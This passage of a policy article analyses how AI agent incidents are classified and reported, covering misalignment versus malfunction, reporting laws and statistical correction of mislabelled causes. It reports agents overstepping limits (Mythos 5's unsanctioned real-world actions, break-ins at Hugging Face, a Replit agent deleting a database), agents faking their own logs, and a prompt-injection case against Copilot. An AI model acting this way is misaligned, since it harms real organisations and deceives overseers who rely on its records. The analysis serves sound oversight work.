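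The July label was based on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic then tested that reasoning by restarting the model from points in the middle of the run and editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. These results are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, because a model that was only misinformed should have become more careful as the evidence improved.

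Opus 4.7's error, by contrast, was at least partly a mistake about permission. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt might have prevented the mistake.

As in the Swedish study of health IT, investigation changed the recorded cause. Anthropic made this change against its own interest, since the new label shifts some of the blame from a set-up it shared with a partner to its own models.

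The misconfiguration still matters under the new label. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* went further, saying the cause was "not a model deciding to break out".

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An accidental connection cannot explain these actions, though this test, like Anthropic's, ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

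The Philadelphia case involved no false information about the environment. Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That word fits the tip poorly, because no restriction prohibited sending it. Sending a tip was arguably the kind of example task Anthropic had requested, so the model passes the user's-task test, although a sensible employee with the same instructions would not have submitted the form.

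The police learned of the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases in its report minimal. In this case the limited impact was partly luck, since the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

### Tracing an error back to its causes

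Investigators can record several causes without choosing a single label. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields and treat an incident as the end of a chain with three kinds of link:

- *System factors* stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
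- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use: how somebody defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it encountered.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in the agent's behaviour, and they come last in the chain. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly.

The word "cognitive" is only a way to sort behaviour. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

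In the Opus 4.7 case, the open connection and the missing limits on targets would be contextual factors. The model's unchecked assumption that the company was part of the exercise would be a cognitive error in the "understanding" category. Someone is responsible for each of these. The partner could close the connection, and Anthropic could name the permitted targets.

System factors are harder to establish, even for the developer. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a definitive root cause.

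The framework needs much more information than a news story provides:

| Information | Examples | What it mainly helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | All three kinds of cause |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, records of changes, access to the model for reruns | System factors; reruns help with all three |
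| Tool information | What each tool let the agent do, its permissions, its errors | Contextual factors |

Ezell and colleagues propose that every report include the less sensitive items, such as the exact version and the list of tools, and that developers keep the rest for investigators who ask.

One example shows why public information is not enough to classify an incident. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be worse than a mistake. The public advisories don't establish which happened, but the assistant's written reasoning might.

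Logs also have to be kept long enough for an incident to come to light. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip and nobody had flagged it, the log could have been deleted seven weeks before the police heard about the tip.

The agents in the Hugging Face case also tried to falsify their own records, so logs are better evidence if the agent cannot access them. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The ones it found were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

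Another weakness was that METR had so much material to review that it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A reviewer that shares an agent's blind spots is poorly placed to judge whether the agent made an honest mistake.

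Ezell and colleagues count "performing an unintended or undesirable task" as a cognitive error, alongside doing the intended task badly. Their framework therefore covers competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but under a heading that suggests a slip. An analyst who counted only cognitive errors would group an agent that misread a web page with one that manipulated a customer into buying something.

### Failures without an attacker

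*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, compiled from public sources, of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It has separate fields for how each event came to light, who or what acted, how independently the agent was working, how the event began and whether anyone suffered real harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
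|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Counting records of weaknesses separately from other records keeps readers from mistaking the overall share with real harm, 38%, for an estimate of how dangerous agents are. More than half of the records describe weaknesses that somebody reported or demonstrated, and hardly any of those hurt anyone, so the overall share depends mostly on how many such reports the catalogue includes.

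"Safety failure" is the most relevant class for harm that nobody wanted, but it is defined only by the absence of an adversary, so it covers both mistakes and competent pursuit of a wrong goal. In one record, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The label doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the instructions or disregarded them.

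The class also covers very different systems, so its total of 92 safety failures is a poor count of misaligned language-model agents. The breakdowns that Kumar and colleagues publish imply that only 38 of the failures involved a generative system that took the action itself. Another 44 involved non-generative systems that control physical machines, where the usual problems are faulty perception and planning. In the other ten, the agent did not take the action itself.

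The registry classifies mechanisms using ten codes from OWASP, a software security organisation, and a record can have several. "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. "Rogue Agents" covers harmful or deceptive behaviour outside an agent's intended function or authorised scope, "including adversary-operated agent use". The Hugging Face agents and a criminal's agent could therefore share this code, although the first case calls for different training and the second for keeping criminals out. The field for adversaries would separate them, so an analyst has to read it together with the code.

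Public sources often omit the most useful information. They do not show how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's tool access is "unknown" in every record. The second reviewer could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the field sees these incidents.

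The registry is still useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still send a false tip to the police, as Claude did in Philadelphia without being attacked.

### Is misalignment a malfunction?

Misalignment is, roughly, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. On one view, misalignment is a malfunction. Under US medical device rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to perform as intended, and nobody intended an agent to break into Hugging Face. The registry's term "safety failure" and Ezell and colleagues' term "cognitive errors" imply much the same view.

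This approach would prevent a provider from recording a skilful intrusion as a success, and would make a legal duty to report malfunctions more likely to cover the intrusion. It also suits cases like that of Opus 4.7, where it is hard to separate the model's aim from its misunderstanding of the exercise.

The objection is that people usually repair a malfunction by making the system better at its work, which can make misalignment worse. In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR attributed cheating in its tests to misalignment because the systems were aware that users did not want it and cheated anyway. Teaching such systems more about users' wishes would not help much if they already know them. More hacking skill would have taken the agents further into Hugging Face, so by the counterfactual test, that harm came from competence.

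However, newer models do not necessarily behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. Even if they did, a more skilled model would cancel out the drop from 80% to 30% if each of its harmful runs did about 2.7 times as much damage.

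The case for a separate category is strong, but coders need a definition of "misalignment" before they can use the term. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions". Its own cybersecurity incidents might not qualify under that definition, because it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls the models misaligned because they pursued that task recklessly. A database that used the narrower definition would count far fewer cases.

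### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Running a system repeatedly offers some evidence about how to classify its failure. It may have learned a wrong goal if it makes the same error every time, while "malfunction" seems more accurate if its errors vary from run to run.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing models' errors into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes between runs:

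incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

They found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They therefore expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

The same formula can be applied to the agent tests. Suppose a model should never take a certain action but takes it in a share *p* of its runs. The squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so incoherence is 1 − *p*:

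| Test | Share of runs with the harmful or unsanctioned action | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, UK AI Security Institute | 21% (9 of 43) | 79% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's simulation | About 80% | About 20% |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's simulation | About 30% | About 70% |

Mythos 5 looks mostly incoherent in one test and mostly consistent in the other. The tests set different tasks and counted different actions, so the model may have behaved consistently within each kind of situation. The measure also makes any rare harm look incoherent, even if the agent acted purposefully when it did harm. An agent can vary between runs and still pursue a goal single-mindedly within one of them. In Anthropic's real incidents, runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 worked around one obstacle after another before it published its package.

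A single run can also make a model's judgement look better than it is. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

Over 90% of the 533 Hugging Face agents that METR counted on the message board at the time joined in. They were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and the high rate doesn't show how consistently they would have acted alone. To find that out, investigators would need to rerun the main model without the messages. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and closed it even to OpenAI's own researchers.

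## What reporting laws ask about cause

Anthropic took six weeks to revise its explanation of the break-ins during its tests, although it had the transcripts and could rerun the models. Reporting laws usually give a company days to report an event. Legislators must therefore decide how much a company has to know about an event's cause before it must report the event. If a law covers only malfunctions, a company has no duty to report until it judges that its system malfunctioned, and the authorities may never learn of events in which the system worked.

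### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definition is the broadest, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report. It covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, and Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of harm that count:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
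- harm to property, communities or the environment

"Use" is enough on its own, so nobody has to decide whether the system worked.

The EU's AI Act is less clear. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a similar but narrower list of harms. Harm to health or property must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The word "incident" presumably adds something to "malfunctioning", most naturally harm from systems that worked, but the Act never defines the word. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarised the rule as applying when "a malfunction of an AI system" leads to one of the harms. A company that relied on this summary could conclude that it didn't have to report harm from a system that had worked.

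The duty to report in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Providers have the most extensive duties, according to DLA Piper (2025). They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for most other cases. They must also report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider therefore has to judge whether its system contributed to the harm, which is easier than judging whether the system malfunctioned.

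The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft makes an infringement of fundamental rights reportable only if it is significant and large in scale. One example is credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain places. Such a system may be doing what its maker specified, so the example fits the broad reading of "incident" better than the narrow one.

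Article 73 has had little effect so far because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one of these rules, which requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments. Article 73 also applies to high-risk systems, so providers will probably file few reports under it before then.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

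California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers these events:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This means that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.
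3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

None of the four requires a malfunction. If a model helped a terrorist with a weapon and enough people died, its developer would have to report the event even though the model did what the terrorist asked.

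The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopts California's definition. Illinois uses it too, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

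In China, the trigger is instead what the model produces. Providers of generative AI must report "illegal content" to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*), and a model could produce such content without malfunctioning.

### Four events under each law

Four examples illustrate the differences. The hospital software that missed a patient's pneumonia and the Crosetto fraud are familiar, and the other two are invented. In the first invented case, emergency-call software ranks two calls correctly, but its screen colours lead a dispatcher to send the ambulance to the less urgent one, and the other patient suffers serious harm. In the second, nobody is hurt, but an AI agent doing routine work inside the company that developed it deletes log entries that would have shown it using a forbidden tool.

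| Event | OECD definition | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonia | Incident | Device law covers the injury | Not reportable |
| Voice fraud | Incident | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Misleading display | Incident | Probably reportable by the provider once Article 73 takes effect | Not reportable |
| Agent that deletes logs | No harm, so at most a hazard | Not reportable | Reportable by the developer, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

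The manufacturer would report the missed pneumonia, a software failure that left a patient needing intensive care, to medical device regulators. Article 73, as enacted in 2024, limits reports on AI medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, because those regulators already collect reports of injuries. In the United States, the manufacturer would report to the FDA.

It is less clear whether the harm would have to be reported if the patient had relied on a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot is not usually a medical device and may not be a high-risk system. If its underlying model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 could apply, since serious harm to one person's health is enough for a serious incident. In California, an injury to one patient would count only if it resulted from tampering with the model's weights or from "loss of control". SB 53 doesn't define loss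 of control, but a wrong answer to a medical question probably wouldn't qualify.

The voice fraud is an incident under the OECD's definition because someone used AI and Moratti lost property, at least until investigators blocked the money. A voice generator sold to the general public is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act. Even if Article 55 applied, the provider would report the fraud only if it learned of it and decided that a working product had been involved in an "incident".

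California's law covers theft by false pretences only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people made the calls. The loss is also far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Even the total losses from AI-related scams that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would be less than that.

The emergency-call software ranked the calls correctly, so its provider could say that nothing malfunctioned and blame the dispatcher. On the broad reading of the EU's definition, the case is still an "incident" that indirectly led to serious harm, and the provider must report it. EU device law avoids the problem by expressly including use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. The AI Act's definition has no equivalent phrase, and adding one would be a simple improvement.

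Only California and the states that copied its definition could require a report on the agent that deleted its logs. Their laws are the narrowest of the group, but they are the only ones that cover an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The developer would have to report the event only if it concluded that the agent's behaviour was deceptive, that no evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour, and that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

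### California's definition and the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of that definition. Arnold and Llerena analyzed it in July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents had arguably used deceptive techniques, although it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to elicit an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk.

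On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR's finding that agents had faked log entries came out later that month. That finding makes the evidence of deception much stronger, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The law doesn't specify how large an increase has to be or what to compare it with.

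Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an event was deceptive, or what it implies about future risk, until someone investigates. A report is meant to start that investigation, so requiring the answers beforehand makes little sense. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but would no longer be necessary.

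OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The same event may have been reportable in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was, but that similar events in future may not be. OpenAI disclosed the event to the AI Office.

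### Reports filed so far

There is no official count of reports under these laws yet. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The summary may contain little about causes, because the state's reporting form only has to include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete the form without saying whether the model failed, a person misused it or someone had configured its environment badly. Developers may also be underreporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

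The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring of 2026 and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk. The companies' reports presumably had not already given it a full count.

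### Reporting the event and finding the cause later

A law can avoid most of these disputes by making companies report an observable event, whatever caused it. In 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a standing order that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system malfunctioned, the driver stopped watching or another driver was at fault. A 2025 amendment relaxed some deadlines and thresholds but kept this approach.

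Without the 30-second window, the order would miss the many crashes in which the system hands control back just before impact. It would also give manufacturers a reason to design systems that switch off when a crash is imminent.

The order seems to have produced far more information. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reports that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. From July 2021 to May 2023, it recorded 522 crashes involving some level of automated driving. This comparison exaggerates the order's effect, because regulators investigate only a small selection of crashes and the number of such cars was growing. Still, a regulator can look for patterns in 522 reports that it could not see in 42 investigations.

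The drawback is that many reports will have nothing to do with the automation. If a human driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, the robotaxi's operator may have to report it. Counting these reports as failures of automated driving would be a serious error, so someone still has to work out the causes afterwards. But a regulator can't recover a report that a company never filed, so it is better off receiving some irrelevant ones that it can discard.

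This approach works best when the event is easy to recognise and the company knows that its system was involved. It would suit the emergency-call software, where the rule could cover any case in which the software ranked a call, the ambulance arrived late and the patient suffered serious harm. It would also suit the agent that deleted its logs, because "an agent altered its own logs without permission" is much easier to establish than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

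Such a rule would be harder to write for the pneumonia case, since many patients get worse after software has read their X-rays. A workable rule might require a report when a doctor reverses the software's result after the patient has been seriously harmed. Voice fraud is harder still, because the provider usually doesn't learn of the crime, and the bank or the police may not know which generator the callers used, or even that the voice was synthetic. Banks and police could report such frauds, but they often couldn't name the provider.

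### Why a company might prefer one label to another

Under all these laws, companies classify their own incidents, and the label can affect how much an incident costs them. "Malfunction" suggests that the product was defective, while "misuse" and "use error" suggest that someone else was at fault. If the law covers only malfunctions, choosing another label can also remove the duty to report.

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the reporting rules, and companies may also face civil claims from people affected, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Suppose a company would pay €2 million in claims if it reported an incident, and a further €15 million fine if it was caught concealing it. Concealment would then cost €17 million if discovered and nothing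 otherwise, so its expected cost is lower than that of reporting when the chance of discovery is below 2/17, or about 12%.

An unclear definition makes silence more attractive. If the company has an even chance of persuading a court that the event wasn't reportable, the expected fine falls to €7.5 million, and staying silent costs less than reporting as long as the chance of discovery is below 21% (2/9.5). This calculation doesn't predict how companies behave, because they also consider their reputations and what is right. But it shows that a regulator can improve reporting by clarifying the definition or making discovery more likely, as well as by raising fines.

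The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure companies about the regulator, but it doesn't stop a victim from suing over the facts in the report.

OpenAI's experience might make other companies cautious about disclosing incidents. It published an account of the Hugging Face break-in and let METR investigate. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Staying silent might not have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI disclosed its own part, and investigators might have traced the attack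 anyway. But Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

A company that discloses voluntarily can also choose which causes outsiders can examine. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards worked. Their review also covered only 18 days. As a result, the public has a much better independent account of why the agents attacked than of why nobody stopped them. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. A standard that required companies to disclose information about their own decisions would make such accounts less one-sided.

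### Confidential reports and public accountability

Reporting systems can help people learn from incidents or hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that few systems try to do both, because the two goals require opposite designs. People are more likely to report a mistake voluntarily if the report is confidential and nobody will punish them for it. To hold companies responsible, victims and voters need to know who did what, and regulators need to be able to impose penalties.

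Aviation deals with this by running several reporting systems. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can voluntarily report unsafe situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it and removes identifying details from the reports. Serious accidents must be reported to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. An AI equivalent of the voluntary system could collect reports of near misses that no current law reliably covers, such as a dangerous answer that a doctor caught in time.

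Voluntary reporting is not enough by itself. Dixon and Frase compare two systems that collected reports of harm to hospital patients in New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state in a similar period. The voluntary system covered only the most serious events, which may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to attribute a 63-fold difference to that alone.

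The evidence that mandatory reports make people safer is weaker. Dixon and Frase say New York's data led to new procedures that helped reduce operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, a fall of eight could easily be due to chance.

Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry, and reports from the public. One benefit is that these groups can check one another. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Coverage of AI incidents would probably be lower, since a bird strike is easy to notice and seldom anyone's fault. But reports from employees and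 the public would make it riskier for a company to conceal an incident, and might contradict the cause it had chosen.

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the state only has to review the reports that developers file. The law also keeps too much confidential, because other developers can't learn from an incident if its only public record is a number in an annual summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the state should share reports with officials who can act on them and, where appropriate, warn the public and vulnerable companies. They point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in because the discussion was public.

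Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for crashes. The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. US law keeps the board's conclusions about probable cause out of civil trials for damages, although lawyers can use the facts it gathers. An AI agency with the same protection could conclude that a system had malfunctioned, or that it had worked and still done harm, without courts using that conclusion to decide a lawsuit. The agency would also need the power to demand logs and rerun models, which METR did not have at OpenAI.

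## Recording causes so that the counts can be used

Even an agency that could demand logs would get some causes wrong, and coders who work from news stories will get more wrong. These mistakes add noise to the counts and can also shrink, hide or create a trend.

Suppose coders recognise 70% of capability cases (harms from competent performance) and wrongly give that label to 10% of all other incidents. If capability cases make up 30% of incidents, the coders correctly label 21% (0.70 × 30%) and wrongly label another 7% (0.10 × 70%), so they record 28%. This is close to the true share only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the true share rises to 50%, the coders record 40% (35% + 5%), so they record a rise of 12 points when the true rise is 20.

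Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo this:

true share = (recorded share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of true capability cases that coders recognise, here 70%. The formula gives (28 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 30% for the earlier period and (40 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 50% for the later one. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce false positives and false negatives.

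The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so a quarter of the files marked "capability" in the earlier period would still be mislabeled.

### What the correction needs

The error rates have to come from a sample of incidents whose causes someone has established with better evidence, such as system logs or a full investigation. A second coder who reads the same news story can't provide that evidence.

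The sample also has to be large enough. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. By their formula, about four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

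Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year and coders record 40% of them as capability cases. Investigators have checked 100 incidents, half of which were true capability cases. The corrected share is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. Checking 500 incidents instead would narrow the interval to about 42% to 58%.

Coders also have to do better than chance. If they gave the capability label to 40% of capability cases and 40% of everything else, they would label 40% of incidents as capability-driven whatever the true share was, and the formula would divide by zero. If they do only slightly better than chance, a small mistake in their estimated error rates produces a large one in the result.

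The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the coders in the example had recorded 7%, the corrected share would be −5%. Chance alone can produce such a result in a small database, but in a large one it suggests that the error rates from the checked sample don't apply to the incidents being counted.

Counts of rare categories are especially hard to correct. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a language model that searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women. The correction worked among reports selected by an initial screen, 78% of which were true cases. In the whole collection, where about one report in a thousand would be a true case, almost any false-positive rate would have produced more false cases than true ones. The MIT category for dangerous capabilities has the same weakness, since it contains at most eight of 988 incidents. A coder who wrongly put one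 in 200 of the other incidents there would add about five.

A count of zero can be equally uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked AI agents' customer conversations and missed most of the known types of defect. When a checker that weak reports no defects, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

### Error rates that change

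If coders make the same mistakes at the same rates in both years, a trend is easier to estimate than a level, because the same errors affect both years. Only if that assumption holds, with 100 checked incidents and 1,000 incidents in each year, the corrected rise of 20 points has a confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points.

Suppose the true share of capability cases rises from 30% to 42%, while better fakes make these cases harder to recognise and sensitivity drops from 70% to 50%. The recorded share falls from 28% to about 27%. A researcher who corrected the 27% using the old error rates would estimate a true share of 28% and report a small fall from 30%, even though the true share had risen by 12 points.

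Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and they were much better at recognising one model's mistakes than the other's. When Fiedler corrected the grades using the same error rates for both models, the result of one comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the error rates separately for each group before comparing them, which for incidents would mean measuring them separately for each year.

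New kinds of AI system change the error rates because some incidents are harder to code than others. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper about faults in industrial machines, reviewers wrongly reported a fault in 58% of the hardest normal cases, while the assumed rate for clear cases was 5% to 10%. The paper corrects each group of cases separately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a sample chosen for convenience gives the wrong correction when errors depend on the kind of case.

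A checked sample from 2023 would contain hardly any break-ins by AI agents, so it would be of little use for estimating how accurately coders classify them. Database maintainers could draw and check a new random sample each year, with enough frauds, medical errors and agent incidents to estimate the error rates for each type.

Changing the coder can also create a false trend. After its pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Repository decided to reclassify every report with its new model and instructions, so that old and new incidents have the same coder. This is much better than switching models partway through a series. Error rates may still differ between old and new incidents, because the new model's training data may include the outcomes of older incidents but won't include those of recent ones.

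The same model can give different answers about the same incident. When the MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 69% consistent.

### What to do with "unknown"

Suppose coders can't tell the cause of 200 out of 1,000 incidents. They label 240 of the other 800 (30%) as capability cases, and the correction raises this to about 267 (33%). The share for the whole database is then 27% if none of the 200 unknown incidents was a capability case, and 47% if all of them were.

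A researcher who leaves out the unknown incidents and reports 33% assumes that those incidents have the same mix of causes as the rest. That is unlikely if, for example, frauds are more often unexplained than car crashes. Counting "unknown" as "no" is worse, because the number of capability cases would then rise whenever companies improved their logs.

Kumar and colleagues give a range for a similar problem in their registry of agent incidents. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which an agent acted, but in 113 records it was debatable whether the agent had acted at all. Excluding those records lowered the share only slightly, to 32%. Classifying them to make the share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. Publishing this wider range is more honest.

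Researchers can sometimes narrow the range if they know how the unknown cases differ from the others. In the HIV example, 19 women refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled those 19 in age, education and other ways, which raised the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. A database could use country, sector and type of harm in the same way, but this works only if those fields explain why some causes are missing.

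### Separating what happened from why

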